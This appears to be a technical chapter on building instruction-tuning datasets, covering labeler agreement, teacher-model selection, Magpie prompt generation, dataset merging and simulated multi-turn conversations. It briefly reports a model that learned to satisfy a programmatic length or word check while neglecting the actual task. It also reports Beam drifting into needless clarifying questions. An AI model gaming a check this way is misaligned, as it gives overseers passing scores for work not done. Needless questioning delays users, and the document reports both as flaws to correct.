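When people rank two replies, the majority's choice wins. With three or more, majority preferences can form a cycle, which OpenAssistant resolved with a voting rule called ranked pairs. In an invented example, three people rank the replies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. Ranked pairs applies the strongest majorities first, which puts A above B and B above C. It then discards the weakest, C over A, because it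 contradicts that order, so the final ranking is A, B, C.

Disagreement on this scale is normal. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their training labelers agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time, when random choice between two answers would give about 50%. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that each labeler independently picks it with probability p. Two labelers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

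$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726,\quad\text{so } p\approx 0.84$$

Each labeler would pick the better answer about 83% of the time. A majority of three would do so about 93% of the time, a solid improvement for three times the labeling cost. OpenAI mostly paid for one label per comparison.

The calculation fails when people want different things. If a third of readers prefer a blunt answer and two-thirds prefer a gentle one, adding votes only makes the gentle one more certain to win. Reviewers should therefore note whether they rejected an answer because it was mistaken or because they disliked it.

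Such disagreements are hard to see in demonstrations because usually only one person answers each prompt. Having two writers answer each of a few dozen prompts costs little and will reveal where the guidelines are unclear.

### Keeping chatbot answers out

Databricks told its staff not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia, which was allowed only for certain categories. Some passages copied from Wikipedia still contain bracketed citation numbers, which Databricks advises users to remove.

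OpenAssistant collected its data just as ChatGPT was becoming popular. It banned people caught pasting ChatGPT's answers and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases, such as "as a large language model", but contributors could avoid detection by removing those phrases. Kilcher and colleagues concede that some generated text will have got through.

Survey research suggests how undetected chatbot answers can change a dataset. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The models' answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for people's answers. They were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for people's answers. While 29.6% of people wanted their data deleted, only 11.1% of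 the models' answers mentioned deletion.

Length and similarity can raise suspicion that a batch of demonstrations includes chatbot answers, but they can't prove that a particular writer used a chatbot. Good guidelines ask for thorough, well-organized answers, and chatbots write that way too. It is safer to have a chatbot answer the same prompts, look for writers whose answers repeatedly resemble its replies, and talk to them before rejecting anything. Paying writers enough for the time a careful answer takes makes them less tempted to use a chatbot.

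### What training on the demonstrations achieved

The best-known InstructGPT results come from the model after reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT on the demonstrations accounts for only part of this improvement. In Ouyang and colleagues' human ratings, GPT-3 scored lowest, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt scored higher, and the SFT model scored higher still. The final InstructGPT model beat the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons.

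The SFT model also allows a fairer comparison with the older academic datasets than InstructGPT does, because it had no RLHF training. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Against the SFT model, which was trained on 12,725 demonstrations, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version won 26.8%. The SFT model had an advantage because some of its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. This advantage is also a reason to collect demonstrations, since a builder can match them to the prompts the model will receive.

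In one test, models had to continue potentially toxic text respectfully. Labelers rated the SFT model's output the least toxic but also liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues thought this might mean that the model wrote very short or broken responses. Training on one-sentence demonstrations could explain the short ones.

OpenAssistant's results are weaker than its summary suggests. Kilcher and colleagues report consistent improvements over base models on standard benchmarks, but a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's average score on seven of them went from 60.33 to 60.28 after fine-tuning. Falcon 40B's average rose from 72.29 to 74.04. These benchmarks measure knowledge and comprehension rather than human preference. The evidence that people liked the models is anecdotal and comes from users who said the models sounded less robotic than commercial ones.

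The rankings may have helped. A Falcon model trained only on the top-ranked conversations scored 1192 in a rating system based on an LLM judge, ahead of ChatGPT's 1110. Another, trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant and other datasets, scored 1053. The order reversed on OpenAI's own collection of tests, where the model trained on the mixture scored 0.44 and the one trained on top-ranked conversations scored 0.26, so the judge's ratings were a poor guide here to how many tasks a model could do.

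### Whose preferences the data carries

Nineteen of OpenAI's labelers answered a demographic survey. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Among 270 OpenAssistant contributors who answered a similar survey, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. That survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably overrepresents the most active volunteers. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Ghodsi said Databricks' writers were spread over 40 countries but were mostly male, with "very few doctors, very few musicians".

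How much this matters depends on the prompt, since a shortage of doctors among the labelers is a problem for medical answers but not for recipes. For questions of taste or politics, OpenAI's evidence is mildly reassuring. It hired a second group of labelers who wrote no training data and took no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. OpenAI also split its training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people in the groups used for training.

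But the second group came from the same hiring firms as the first, so the test is weak evidence about, for example, retired people in Brazil. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that other people's preferences counted too. The researchers wrote the instructions and decided hard cases, customers chose the prompts, and the first customers on the waiting list were OpenAI's own employees. Labelers also had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted.

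Dataset builders can't represent everyone, but they can record who wrote each demonstration. Hugging Face left the fields about annotators blank in its description of *No Robots*, so users can't check whose views the dataset contains. When a subject especially affects one group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to that group's members. Builders can do this more easily when hiring writers than when correcting a finished dataset.

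### Human and model answers to the same prompts

In the ideal experiment, people and a strong model would answer the same prompts, researchers would train one copy of a base model on each set of answers, and users would choose between the two trained models without knowing which was which. Each published comparison covers only part of this design.

Model-written answers have made better training data than human-written ones when the measure was accuracy. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that student models learned more from GPT-4's or Claude 3.5's solutions to problems than from human-annotated ones. It investigates two possible reasons, that the teacher models spell out more steps and that their text is closer to what the student would have written anyway. We can infer little from either about letters of condolence or travel plans, which have no correct solution.

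LLM judges also favor model-written answers, but their preference is questionable evidence that those answers are better. In *HREF* (2024), every judge strongly preferred model answers when comparing them directly with human ones. Yet the same judges agreed with people more often when they had a human answer to consult than when they had a model's answer. So the human answers contained information about quality that the judges could use but didn't reward in direct comparisons. Hugging Face also warned users of *No Robots* that judges such as GPT-4 prefer models trained on GPT output, and recommended testing with human voters as well.

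Human writers did better than models in long role-play conversations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) found that ratings of model replies fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of human replies held steady. The study did not train a model on these replies, so we can only guess that human-written ones would make a better dataset. Still, the result suggests spending a limited budget for human writing on the later turns of long conversations before single questions, which models already answer well.

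### What people still write

Even when models produce most of the answers, people usually supply the starting material. Databricks proposed in 2023 that its employees' prompts could serve as samples for a model to generate millions more, much as in Self-Instruct. Human-written instructions still gave better results than model-generated ones in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025).

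People also write demonstrations that depend on information that outside models don't have, such as the handwritten conversations about Beam's identity. In specialist subjects, writing the task is often harder than writing the answer, because the writer has to know which questions come up in practice and where a plausible answer goes wrong.

Experts can record their knowledge in a rubric, a list of requirements for a good answer to one prompt. For a user who takes a blood thinner and asks about ibuprofen, a pharmacist might require that the answer mention the higher risk of bleeding, recommend asking a doctor or pharmacist first, and not suggest stopping the blood thinner. Writing a single demonstration would take the pharmacist about as long, but the rubric can be used to grade any model's answers to that question, including those of future teacher models.

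## Extending an existing collection

The answers in a chat log go out of date much faster than the questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected from a free website where about 210,000 people tried 25 language models between April and August 2023. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, which was far weaker than GPT-4 even then. Zheng and colleagues thought the prompts alone were valuable and suggested that others have better models answer them again.

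### New answers to old prompts

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues extended an existing collection of conversations in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (March 2025). They left out conversations flagged as toxic and kept the first user message from each of the remaining 732,392. More than a third of those messages were duplicates, and removing them left 453,889 prompts.

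Two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Google's much smaller Gemma-2-27B-IT, then answered every prompt. Ma and colleagues discarded answers longer than 2,000 tokens, assuming that the model was repeating itself, but this removed fewer than a thousand from Llama's set. They trained several base models on the resulting data and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, so the scores reflect an LLM judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

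| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts by | Answers by | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, picked at random | People | 25 models, 2023 | 4.10 |
| Original answers, best available | People | 25 models, 2023 | 4.15 |
| Magpie, best-scoring version | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 6.40 |
| New answers | People | Gemma-2-27B | 6.40 |
| New answers | People | Llama-3.1-405B | 6.82 |

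The second row shows that filtering an old collection may do little to improve it. When a prompt had several original answers, Gemma chose the best one, but the score rose by only 0.05, less than the variation between repeated tests. Choosing among answers helps little when most of them are poor. Replacing the original answers with newer ones added 2.67 points.

### How Magpie gets prompts from a model

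The Magpie datasets in that comparison contain no human writing. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that an instruction-tuned model will write a user's question if it receives only the marker that opens a user message. The model continues the text with what normally follows that marker, which is a request such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" When the model reaches the end marker, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model answers its own question. Repeating this with random sampling produces a different question each time.

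The method works even on models whose trainers masked the prompts, which is surprising because those models were never trained to write user messages. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models still learned what kinds of prompts were in their training data, but haven't tested this. The builder must be able to control the model's markers, which usually means using an open-weight model.

Generating prompts adds little to the cost of a dataset. For three million examples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a four-GPU server spent about an hour and a half on the prompts and 50 hours on the answers. The total cost was $0.12 per thousand examples, or $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Using existing human prompts would save only about 3% of the computing time, so the choice between human and generated prompts should depend on which are better.

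Without a system message, the model generates mostly requests for information and few prompts that require reasoning. Llama-3-8B scored 47.9% on GSM8K after training on 300,000 filtered Magpie examples, compared with 71.7% for Meta's official assistant. To get more reasoning prompts, Xu and colleagues put a system message before the empty user message, describing the model as, for example, a mathematics assistant. Adding 150,000 mathematics, code and reasoning examples raised the score to 63.1%. The same method can produce prompts in a chosen language.

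### Human prompts and model-written prompts

Early evidence seemed to favor model-written prompts, but it didn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. In the Magpie paper, Llama-3-8B won 14.6% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo after training on 652,000 WildChat conversations, and 25.1% after training on 300,000 Magpie examples. An LLM judged the comparisons, and both figures are adjusted for answer length. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Magpie's came from a different teacher, so the gap could have come entirely from the answers.

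Ma and colleagues removed that difference by using the same teacher and the same number of examples:

| Examples | Teacher | Model-written prompts | Human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B | 5.82 | 6.50 |

The evidence doesn't support attributing the gap solely to the prompts, as they do. They had a model grade about 453,000 human-prompt examples and kept the best 49,052, about a ninth of the pool. A builder who starts with only 50,000 human prompts may see a smaller advantage. The prompts may also include test questions. Zheng and colleagues, who helped create MT-Bench, warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from it, and removing toxic messages and duplicates wouldn't take those out.

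The full dataset, with Llama's answers, also beat the best Magpie set on Gemma-2-9B (6.79 to 6.47) and Qwen-2.5-7B (7.10 to 5.61). The exception was OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, where Magpie led by 6.85 to 6.49. On that model, the human prompts scored higher on the first turn (7.50 to 7.16) but lower on the second (5.39 to 6.50). The Magpie set included multi-turn conversations, whereas Ma and colleagues had kept only first messages. This difference probably explains some of the second-turn gap but not all of it, since the other three student models scored above 6 on the second turn after the same single-turn training. When reusing only first messages, it makes sense to get multi-turn data from another source.

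Human prompts can also be useful in another language. Ma and colleagues machine-translated theirs into Japanese and generated new Japanese answers. Four of the five student models trained on this data beat their official releases on a Japanese version of MT-Bench. The training helped with writing, role-play and science, but not much with Japanese history or social customs. Student models did better on those subjects if they had already been further pretrained on Japanese text.

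### Picking prompts from chat logs

People used the LMSYS website to test chatbots, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that they tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early in a session. Keeping only first messages may therefore raise the share of prompts that a builder least wants. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of the conversations, but Zheng and colleagues found many harmful ones that it had missed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful content remains in their dataset.

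Chat logs also contain a lot of repetition that a search for exact duplicates won't find. When Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by topic, two groups held many prompts built from the same template, which someone had probably submitted with a script. Five groups were about coding and software. Someone building an assistant for letters and travel plans would have to choose prompts by topic, because a random sample would contain too much programming.

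WildChat is more recent and a better guide to ordinary use. The version that Reflection AI used for Beam includes prompts up to August 2025. It too contains clusters of near-identical prompts, so the team allowed any one prompt to appear at most three times in a cluster.

Adding requirements to old prompts can also produce new, harder ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI did this with WildChat requests, using requirements that a short program could check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. An LLM judge also had to confirm that each reply addressed the request, because a model trained on the program's check alone learned to satisfy the requirement and neglect the task. Reflection AI used these tasks for reinforcement learning, but the same two checks would work for selecting demonstrations.

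### Whether the strongest model teaches best

Once the prompts are settled, the builder chooses a teacher model to answer them. Very small students can learn more from a weaker teacher than from the obvious choice, the strongest model the builder can afford and may legally use. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts, then trained students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B. They compare this to giving a college textbook to primary school children. Students also tended to do relatively well with teachers from their own model family.

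The most striking result comes from a separate test with one student model, in which training on GPT-4's answers led to an average score of 5.7, compared with 16.2 for answers from Qwen2.5-72B. It is also the least convincing result. LLM judges gave both scores, and Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly because its answers were shorter, so the gap may reflect the judges' preferences more than GPT-4's quality as a teacher.

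To predict a teacher's value without training a student, they proposed a score called the compatibility-adjusted reward:

$$\text{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here r is the average grade that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, L is the student's average loss on those answers before training, and β, set to 3, controls how much the loss lowers the score. Suppose one teacher's answers earn a grade of 10 with a loss of 0.5, and another's earn 11 with a loss of 0.7. The first teacher scores 10 / 2.5 = 4.0 and the second 11 / 3.1 = 3.5, so the first is the better choice despite its lower grade.

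The adjustment made little difference. On average, the ranking by CAR had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking of teachers, compared with 0.87 for the best reward model alone and 0.43 for the student's perplexity alone. In this experiment, the quality of the answers predicted a teacher's value much better than their closeness to the student did.

In Ma and colleagues' English results, all four students learned more from Llama-3.1-405B than from the weaker teacher, Gemma-2-27B. This was true even of Gemma-2-9B, which belongs to the weaker teacher's family. The students had 7 to 13 billion parameters and may have been large enough to benefit from the stronger model's answers.

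The order reversed in Japanese, where Gemma scored slightly higher than Llama on the test (7.10 to 6.79) and its students scored higher by 0.6 to 1.4 points. A ranking of teachers in English is therefore a poor basis for choosing one for another language. It is safer to have two or three candidates answer a few thousand prompts, train the student on each set of answers, and have people who speak the language compare the results.

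### Choosing answers that fit the student

A builder can use different teachers for different prompts. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) introduced GRAPE, a method that collects several answers to each prompt and keeps the one to which the student model assigned the highest probability before training. The idea is that an answer the student was already likely to produce teaches the task while disturbing less of what the student learned in pretraining.

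They tested it on about 80,000 mathematics, coding and logic problems, using only answers that had passed a correctness check:

| Student | Answers from Llama-3.1-405B | Three times as many answers | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

These are average scores on coding and mathematics tests. The paper highlights a gain of 13.8 points over the strongest teacher, but only the Qwen student gained that much; the other three gained about 3 to 5 points.

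Anyone who copies the method should compare answers by their average log-probability per token, because total probability is a product of numbers below 1 and shrinks with each added token. A 20-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.012. A 10-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.7 has a total of about 0.028, so it would rank higher by total probability even though each of its tokens is less likely.

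Fit still matters when all the answers are correct. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. The teachers with higher test scores did not consistently produce better students. The finding is narrower than the title suggests, because the restriction removes a strong teacher's main advantage of getting hard questions right.

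Hu and colleagues then collected answers from 30 teachers and estimated how large a change each answer would require in the student's weights. Their estimate is

$$S=(1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2+\lambda\,d_A d_Q\,(\mu_A\cdot\mu_Q)$$

Here d_A and d_Q are the student's average losses on the answer and the question, μ_A and μ_Q are the averages of its internal representations of their tokens, and λ balances the two terms. An answer scores low if the student predicts it easily and the representations of its tokens vary. For each question, the method picks one answer at random from the lowest-scoring fifth. This worked better than always picking the lowest-scoring answer, whose score is more likely to be low because of an estimation error.

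With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student averaged 60.3 on six tests, compared with 56.8 for the next-best method and 31.5 for selecting by perplexity alone. The perplexity runs seem to have picked the answers that surprised the student most, so their low score is probably not evidence against GRAPE, which also selects by probability. The perplexity ranking had a correlation of −0.84 with the weight changes the answers would cause, while the new score, which uses much the same information, had a correlation of +0.84.

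Most of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, but two studies also found gains on open-ended prompts by sampling ten answers from one teacher. Hu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the teacher, and their selection method raised the same student's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, to 68.6, compared with 62.7 for the next-best method. Zhang and colleagues measured their gain with an LLM judge. Sampling several answers and keeping a well-fitting one is therefore worth trying even with a single teacher. The builder should check quality first, because a dull or evasive answer can be very easy to predict.

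### Answers the student writes itself

Zhang and colleagues found that a student model scored lower when trained on its own answers than on other models' answers, so the closest answers are not always the best. They fine-tuned a model on other models' solutions, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on those. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 36.8 with the original data to 29.4 with the new solutions. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the solutions.

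Studies from 2026 had more success by giving the model something extra to work with when it wrote or judged answers. *SHARD* (2026) had models reframe their own replies to be both safe and helpful, then trained them on the results. Llama-3.1-8B's new replies won 89.7% of helpfulness comparisons with its original ones. For some models, replies reframed by the much larger Qwen3.5-122B were no better to train on, perhaps because a model's own text already matches its style.

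When the student begins each answer itself and a teacher guides it from there, the main benefit may be that the student forgets less. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on finance in several ways. Training on reference answers raised its finance score the most, from 34.2 to 62.3, but lowered its general score from 57.8 to 49.1. With the teacher's guidance, the finance score rose to 59.5 and the general score fell only to 55.2. A builder adding one specialty to a general assistant may well prefer the second result.

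A method from October 2026 keeps the existing answers but penalizes harmless rewordings of them less than ordinary SFT does. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the same model as teacher and student, and show the existing answer only to the teacher. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y,y_{<i})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\bigr)$$

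Here x is the prompt, y is the existing answer, y_{<i} is the part of it before token i, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose the prompt asks whether the moon or the sun is bigger, and the existing answer is "The sun." Ordinary SFT treats "The" as the only acceptable first token. A teacher that has seen this answer might give "The" a probability of 0.8 and "Sun" 0.15, so training pushes the student away from "Sun" less strongly. Across several tasks with Qwen and Llama models, the method achieved higher accuracy than SFT on the new task and generally did less damage to other abilities.

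### Teaching Beam when to decline

Some demonstrations have to come from the student because they depend on what it knows, like the examples, described earlier, that taught Beam to admit ignorance. Reflection AI took the questions from web pages in Beam's own pretraining data. One asks which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). The team removed questions that were ambiguous, time-sensitive or based on a false premise, since a wrong answer to one of those wouldn't show a lack of knowledge. With invented counts for 16 sampled answers per question, the selection rules work like this:

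| Correct | Declined | Wrong | Example kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 | Declining |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | The correct answer |
| 9 | 0 | 7 | None |
| 0 | 3 | 13 | None |

The rules leave out doubtful cases, such as the third row, where the model is right about half the time. The team used a version of Beam that had already been trained to decline, because a model that almost never declines would supply hardly any examples of declining, even for questions it always gets wrong, as in the fourth row.

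In the finished set, 66% of responses declined to answer and 33% were correct answers. The correct answers matter because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. The set made up 0.91% of the examples in that stage of Beam's training but only 0.03% of the tokens, because the answers were so short.

The demonstrations were meant to give reinforcement learning something to build on. That stage awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing scored better on average than declining only when the model had a better than even chance of being right. Of the test questions that Beam declined at low reasoning effort, the share it answered wrongly at high effort fell from 41% before this stage to 12% after it. Beam gave fewer wrong answers but not more right ones. The published results don't separate the effect of the demonstrations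 from that of the later training.

### Merging two large collections

Merging collections raises a different problem, because each has its own balance of subjects and conversation types. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares two of the largest open SFT datasets. Tulu-3-SFT-Mix, with about 940,000 examples, was used to train the Tülu 3 assistant. Hugging Face built SmolTalk, with about 1.1 million examples, to train its small SmolLM2 models.

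They had Llama-3.3-70B label each example by task, difficulty, safety, language, and the quality of the prompt and the answer. The labeling software was originally built for Magpie and looked only at the first turn, so they extended it to read whole conversations. Over 80% of the prompts in both datasets rated as good or excellent. The contents were very different:

| | Tulu-3-SFT-Mix | SmolTalk |
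|---|---|---|
| Conversation type | 95% single-turn | 70% multi-turn |
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | About 10% | About 30% |

Poor prompts usually came with poor answers in single-turn examples, but in multi-turn examples the answers were often good because the user cleared up the confusion in a later message. A filter that rejects conversations for an unclear opening would therefore lose useful demonstrations of how to handle one.

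For a trial, Djuhera and colleagues took 100,000 examples from each dataset and kept only those with an excellent prompt and a high-scoring answer. Multi-turn examples needed the top score of 5, and single-turn ones had to be above the median. This left about 80,000. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each set:

| Test | Tulu sample | SmolTalk sample | Top-rated only | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
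| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 50.6 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 66.6 | 69.5 |
| Average of 14 tests | 48.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 48.6 |

Choosing the top-rated examples lowered the scores for instruction following and code because it changed the balance of tasks. Requests for information, many of which contain detailed instructions, fell to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. Any single quality threshold can change the balance in this way. If half of a dataset is mathematics and 80% of it passes, while only 40% of the other half does, mathematics will make up two-thirds of what remains.

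The repair relaxed the thresholds to bring back underrepresented tasks. It admitted some prompts rated only good if their answers scored very highly, and some weaker answers to excellent prompts. This restored only about 3,000 examples. Mathematics improved, and the code score recovered most of its loss, though that gain amounts to only four of HumanEval's 164 problems. Instruction following fell slightly further on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 49.2 to 52.5 on the smaller SmolLM2. The unfiltered SmolTalk sample still had the best average for both models.

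The merged dataset did better at full size. TuluTalk, as the researchers called it, has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tulu and 27% fewer than SmolTalk:

| Test, Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu-3-SFT-Mix | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |

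On SmolLM2, the averages were 35.2, 35.5 and 35.9. TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is so small that another training run might reverse it, so the stronger result is that TuluTalk did about as well with less data. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and the ability to follow checkable instructions, but not whether people prefer the model's replies. A dataset with more examples of editing and advice might please users more without raising any of these scores.

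Collections being merged often share prompts because their builders drew on the same sources. Zhang and colleagues found 350,400 prompts with at least two different answers in the training data for Tülu 3 and OLMo-2. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 34.2 on their tests after training on all 1.03 million answers, 32.8 with one random answer per prompt, and 35.9 with the answer that best fitted the model. The other two models they trained also did best with the best-fitting answers, so builders can choose which answer to keep for each shared prompt before deleting the duplicates.

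## Building multi-turn and human-like conversations

Merging collections doesn't always produce enough long conversations. SmolTalk is mostly multi-turn, but *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that open training recipes still rely mainly on single questions and answers. Builders often simulate the conversations they lack, and many want the simulated assistant to be "human-like", a term that covers at least six features, only some of which help the user.

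| Feature | Invented example | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of earlier turns | Suggesting only vegetarian dishes to a user who mentioned being vegetarian | Essential in most long conversations |
| Asking useful questions | Asking about the budget before planning a trip | Helps if the answer would change the reply |
| Matching length to the request | One line for a unit conversion, a page for a cover letter | Saves reading time |
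| Casual wording | "You'll need a visa", not "It is necessary to obtain a visa" | Mostly changes the impression, though plain words are easier to follow |
| Warmth | "That sounds like a rough week" | Can be what a grieving user wants, but only changes the impression of a tax answer |
| Claims to feelings or a personal life | "I burned mine the first time too" | None, and the claim is false |

### What people notice

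When people explain what makes a chatbot seem human, they mostly talk about how it converses. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Of these, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% mentioned how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth.

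A second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the chatbot's design. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone, emojis, varying response speeds and more empathy. On a five-point scale, people rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version, but no more intelligent or competent. Human-likeness ratings rose clearly in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, and the effects on trust also differed by country.

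Matching length to the request may matter more as models improve. Reflection AI had annotators rate Beam's replies every two weeks on nine attributes, including coverage, tone and focus (the absence of tangents, filler and repetition). Coverage influenced overall preference most when the model was weak, but focus gained influence later, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

A model's claims to a personal life are easy to miss when checking data. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who gets anxious at parties and asks how the model copes. The model replies that deep breaths have helped, and that it sometimes sets itself the goal of having one short conversation. The advice would be just as useful without the invented experience.

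One study tested four models from 2024 in simulated five-turn conversations, with opening messages meant to invite human-like replies. For most of the 14 human-like behaviors tracked, more than half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Once one reply contained such a behavior, the next was more likely to contain another. Checking only the first reply in each conversation would therefore miss many claims of invented experiences.

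### What multi-turn training adds

Graf and colleagues make multi-turn data cheaply, without simulating a user's reactions. They take an existing prompt, such as a question about pruning roses, and make it the last message of a new conversation. GPT-4.1 writes the earlier user messages from that prompt alone. Some are rewordings, as if the user wanted another attempt, and others are related questions, perhaps about fertilizer. A model then writes the assistant's replies.

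To measure the effect, they had GPT-4.1 choose the better of a model's final reply in a conversation and its reply to the same request asked alone. A win rate below 50% for the reply in the conversation means that the conversation made the model worse. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 30.1% after its original SFT and 42.9% after further training on 10,000 of the new conversations. When some of these were replaced with conversations in which a model also played the user and reacted to each reply, the win rate was 41.9%.

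The extra SFT lowered the IFEval score from 81.3 to 76.7 and MMLU from 66.7 to 61.4. When the researchers added similar data during preference tuning instead, the multi-turn win rate rose from 35.0% to 41.2%, IFEval fell by only about a point, and MMLU held steady. They suspect that SFT transfers more of the teacher's weaknesses, and recommend either preference tuning or a strong teacher.

Each question in the test makes sense by itself, as in much of the training data, so a model can do well without remembering anything from the user's earlier turns. The test measures whether replies stay good in a long conversation, but a builder needs other data to teach the model to use what the user said earlier.

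### How Reflection AI simulated conversations for Beam

Reflection AI used a simulated user that reacts to the assistant. The team started from its WildChat prompts, with repeats capped at three per cluster, and aimed for variety in subject (such as finance, education and entertainment) and type of conversation (such as brainstorming, casual chat and editing). The conversations ran from 1 to 32 turns.

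The team cut each conversation at the first assistant reply that repeated an earlier one word for word, or at the first follow-up message that an LLM judge considered unnecessary. Suppose a user gets a good cover letter by turn 5 and spends the next seven turns exchanging thanks with the assistant. Cutting the conversation after turn 5 keeps the five useful turns that would be lost by deleting all of it.

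Other filters removed whole conversations if they contained text that wasn't in English, if the assistant revealed its system instructions for no good reason, or if it guessed at something it couldn't know, such as today's exchange rate when it had no live data. The finished conversations made up 15.1% of the examples in that stage of training but 24.5% of the tokens.

A separate, smaller set taught the model to keep track of instructions. The simulated user introduced or changed a requirement at a planned point in the conversation:

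| Behavior | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Keep a standing instruction | "Use metric units" in turn 1 still applies in turn 6 |
| Apply an instruction only when its condition is met | "If you give me a recipe, list the allergens" |
| Combine a standing instruction with a one-time request | Metric units throughout, and "make this one a table" |
| Replace an earlier instruction | "Actually, use ounces from now on" |

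Each conversation came with a list of the instructions still in force at the end, so a judge could check the final reply against it. The SFT set included only conversations whose final reply had succeeded.

In some of Beam's tool-use tasks, the simulated user held back information the assistant needed, so the assistant had to ask for it. After training on these tasks, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team corrected this during reinforcement learning by penalizing needless follow-up questions and requests for clarification made in place of an answer. A builder who relies on SFT alone could try adding demonstrations in which the request is clear and the assistant answers without asking anything.

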